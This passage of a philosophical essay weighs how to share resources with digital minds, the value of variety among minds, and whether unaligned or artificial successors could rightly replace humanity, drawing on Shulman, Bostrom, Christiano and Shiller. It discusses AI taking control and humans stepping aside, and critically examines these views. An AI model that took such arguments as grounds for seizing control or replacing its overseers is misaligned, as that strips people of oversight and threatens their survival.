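Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that we have a reason not to create such beings, because their claims might be so strong that we would owe them nearly everything we have. Shulman and Bostrom say one could defend this conclusion with Narveson's principle that we should make people happy, not make happy people. They think most people would reject the strict form of that principle, since it implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. But Agar's point doesn't seem to depend on it. A couple may believe that a new child's happiness would have value and still decline to have one because caring for it would ruin the children they already have.

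Once the child is born, the couple can't give this as a reason to neglect it. Similarly, once super-beneficiaries exist, we no longer have to ask whether we have reason to create them, only how to share with them.

Livermore draws a related contrast between his cases of scarce medicine and scarce fertility treatment. Equal respect seems to count more heavily against favouring the small group with the rare culture in the medicine case, where lives are at stake.

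To see why, he asks what people would agree to before they knew how their lives would turn out. They would probably want some insurance against being badly off. Giving priority to rare ways of life would insure them against having unusual experiences, but it isn't clear why they would want this insurance, since unusual people can be rich and powerful. So this reasoning does not make the rarity of the small group's culture a reason to give the group the medicine. It gives much less guidance about the fertility treatment, because it is hard to ask what people would agree to when their existence depends on the decision.

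With digital minds, the two kinds of decision are linked. We might create them for the sake of welfare or variety, but we would then have to treat them as individuals with claims of their own, and fast copying could multiply those claims within days. It would therefore be wise to settle the terms of sharing before creating anyone. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get all the resources.
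- (B) Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For humans, C may also be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds are expected to make the world so rich that a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be far more than we have now. C therefore seems an attractive compromise for people who are unsure which moral view is right and for those who want to avoid conflict.

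The bargain might be hard to keep. If all the resources could support a thousand trillion digital minds, the human share could support a hundred billion, and each year a utilitarian could ask why a few humans should keep that share. Shulman and Bostrom recognise this problem and suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the bargain.

This raises the question of whether we may design minds to agree with us. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's desires before birth. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to choose some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and that a digital mind could perhaps respect human interests without inner conflict. But having to choose preferences doesn't entitle programmers to choose them for their own benefit. Parents who had to pick their daughter's character from a list would still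 wrong her by picking servility because it suited them.

Limits on copying are easier to defend, because we would probably accept them for ourselves. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments might then require parents to set aside enough money to support each child, or they might issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds would not discriminate against them for being made of silicon. We would give up some good lives, as we do now when we decide that a family or a city is large enough.

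### People who welcome new kinds of mind

Livermore thinks the value of variety gives us a reason to favour technologies that could produce new forms of experience. He mentions bringing back approximations of extinct species, building organisms from amino acids not found in nature, and, if consciousness doesn't depend on biology, artificial intelligence. He thinks this reason holds despite at least some risk, but he doesn't claim that the benefits of any of these technologies outweigh the drawbacks.

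How much risk the variety of new minds could justify depends on how much that variety is worth. If it adds 2 to a future worth 100, then variety alone could justify at most about a 2% chance of losing everything. If variety matters only when choosing between otherwise equally good futures, it could justify practically no risk.

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a different reason to welcome new kinds of mind. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and the paper argues that something very precious may lie outside the range of lives that humans can live. We can't rule this out, so we have a reason to develop the means to investigate. The argument depends on our ignorance of what is valuable. It supports exploring unfamiliar ways of being more than it supports filling the universe with them, and a few careful explorers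 might be enough to start with.

Bostrom (2008) also argued, in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, that some posthuman ways of being, which involve capacities far beyond those of any present human, would be very worthwhile, and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman. If existing people become posthuman, the world gains a new kind of mind but no additional minds, and the benefit goes to those people. Even Narveson could favour that, though he would have no such reason to create posthumans from scratch.

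MacAskill concludes from the Saturation View that even if everyone in the future lived a joyful life, and their lives varied a great deal, they might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives resembled human ones and there were no artificial or alien-like minds. This depends on how much valuable experience lies beyond the human range, which nobody knows. Even if he is right, we wouldn't necessarily have reason to hurry, because having more value at stake can strengthen the case for waiting.

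He also suggests that variety could be what he calls a moral public good, something that many people value but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. Suppose ten groups all live the same way of life, the one they find best. A group that switched to a different one would lose 2 units of welfare, but every group values each additional way of life in the world at 1 unit. A group that switches alone loses 2 and gains 1, so none of them does. If nine groups switch to nine different ways of life, each of the nine loses 2 and gains 9, and the tenth gains 9 and loses nothing. Everyone would prefer this outcome, but they would need an agreement to reach it.

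The agreement works only because the groups already value variety. If they didn't, somebody would have to make them live differently for a value they rejected, and most of us would object to that much more than we would regret the sameness. The groups would also have to decide which of them could keep the best life. They might find it easier to agree before creating their descendants than to ask living people to switch.

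The biologist Michael Levin also welcomes a wide range of minds, in an essay titled *The Space of Possible Minds*, like Shanahan's. He hopes that radically different beings will learn to live together in ways that benefit them all, which he calls "synthbiosis". He compares artificial intelligences to children, who also repeat things they don't understand and sometimes reject their makers' values. He expects humans to diverge into many kinds of hybrid within a decade or two, as they add new senses and mental abilities.

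Levin argues that we should recognise unfamiliar minds and care for them, not that the world is better for having more of them. Someone who saw no positive value in creating minds could accept his whole argument. Levin also thinks that our own cells and organs pursue goals and solve problems, and that we are bad at noticing such intelligence. If some of these agents turned out to have experiences, the world would already contain more kinds of mind than we thought, and we could discover some of that variety without creating anything.

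### Whether we would get the minds we hope for

People can long for strange new minds and still oppose the most likely way of producing them. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe science fiction readers who would feel betrayed if humanity built machines that could think and feel and then enslaved them. They say they are such readers themselves, and that their love for friends and neighbours doesn't feel so different from their love for the alien minds we might build or meet. Yet they don't expect an uncontrollable artificial intelligence to fill the universe with minds worth having. Yudkowsky thinks that losing even one important value, such as our dislike of endless repetition, could ruin the future.

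*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this expectation. An AI is unaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. The post suggests that much of people's pessimism about such systems comes from a stereotype of them as machines that want only to make paperclips. If unaligned AIs were conscious, or had preferences that they managed to satisfy, their existence could have value on a utilitarian view even if they ignored our preferences.

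The answer depends partly on what such systems would be like and partly on what makes an outcome good. Suppose an unaligned AI created a quadrillion happy copies of itself. On the total view, this might be a magnificent future. Someone who values variety would object that the copies are all alike, but might still think this future better than an empty universe. Neither judgement would make it permissible for the AI to kill us first.

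Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, addressed the same question in 2018 by distinguishing an AI that deserves our compassion from one whose plans for the universe we should welcome. A conscious machine might deserve kind treatment and still have goals that would produce nothing of value. Christiano thought it would be as accurate to compare artificial minds to an automated PepsiCo maximising profit across the galaxy as to compare them to our children, as optimists do. He also worried that people would build systems that were good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

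Christiano nevertheless thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that we could be happy for them to take our place. In his main example, we simulate the evolution of an intelligent species and then hand it control of our world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and that might be better than each running a 10% risk of extinction by trying to build an aligned AI. To stop selfish civilisations from exploiting generous ones, each would first test whether the simulated species would do the same for others. Christiano admitted that the proposal was crazy, and a reader objected that predicting how aliens would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI.

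His practical advice was much more conventional. He thought we should strongly prefer an aligned AI even to a successor that would probably be good, because an aligned AI would give us more time to think before doing anything irreversible. He expected that people who better understood what makes life worth living would fill the universe with an enormous variety of wonderful experiences. He saw a good successor only as a backup in case alignment proved too difficult.

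### Adding minds and replacing them

Christiano was looking for a successor in case we couldn't safely keep control. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should step aside even if we could stay:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, without our worst traits.
2. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations much better, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
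3. Resources are finite, and they would support much better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures instead of humans.
4. So we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the resources to them.

Under Shiller's proposal, each human generation could be smaller than the one before, without killing anybody or forcing people not to have children. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this, and says only that it would be the good and decent thing to do. He accepts that some readers will treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

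He defends the second premise by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't gain a little if future generations would lose far more as a result. He thinks that if it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small benefit, it is hard to deny that we should make a small sacrifice for a better one.

This premise concerns which minds to create when we are going to create some anyway, so it doesn't assume that adding happy minds makes the world better. Frick also thinks that a woman who is going to have one of two possible children has a reason to have the happier one. So rejecting the value of additional minds is not enough to protect humanity from replacement. Someone who thinks additional minds are good can want the new minds as well as the old ones, and so need not want to replace anyone.

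The conflict arises only when there isn't room for both humans and artificial minds. Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion humans at welfare level 80 or a hundred billion artificial minds at level 90.

| Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| 10 billion humans | 800 billion |
| 100 billion artificial minds | 9,000 billion |
| 10 million humans and 99.9 billion artificial minds | 8,991.8 billion |

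On the total view, complete replacement is the best of the three. But keeping ten million humans would reduce total welfare by only 8.2 billion units, or about 0.09%.

Shiller responds to the objection that humans contribute to the world's diversity. He agrees that a planet full of identical artificial creatures would lack something valuable, but he thinks artificial minds could differ from one another far more than humans do. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives merely for the sake of diversity. He adds that we could keep a token number of humans if we wanted to preserve the species.

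On a measure like Weitzman's, how much variety the world would lose if humans disappeared depends on how closely the new minds resembled us. It would lose little if some of them were almost human, but a great deal if they were all very different, in which case the token humans would have value out of proportion to their numbers. Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things is another reason to keep humans, and it applies whether or not anything similar survives.

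These reasons don't have to be very strong to justify a loss of 0.09%. But a population of ten million would still mean the end of nearly all human families, and many people would consider that a large loss to themselves, so it is doubtful that Shiller's second premise applies. With ten thousand times the resources, all ten billion humans could stay and use only 0.01% of them, the share that Shulman and Bostrom give humans in their compromise. A civilisation that expected to reach other stars could therefore add new minds without replacing its own people, if it was willing to wait until it had the resources.
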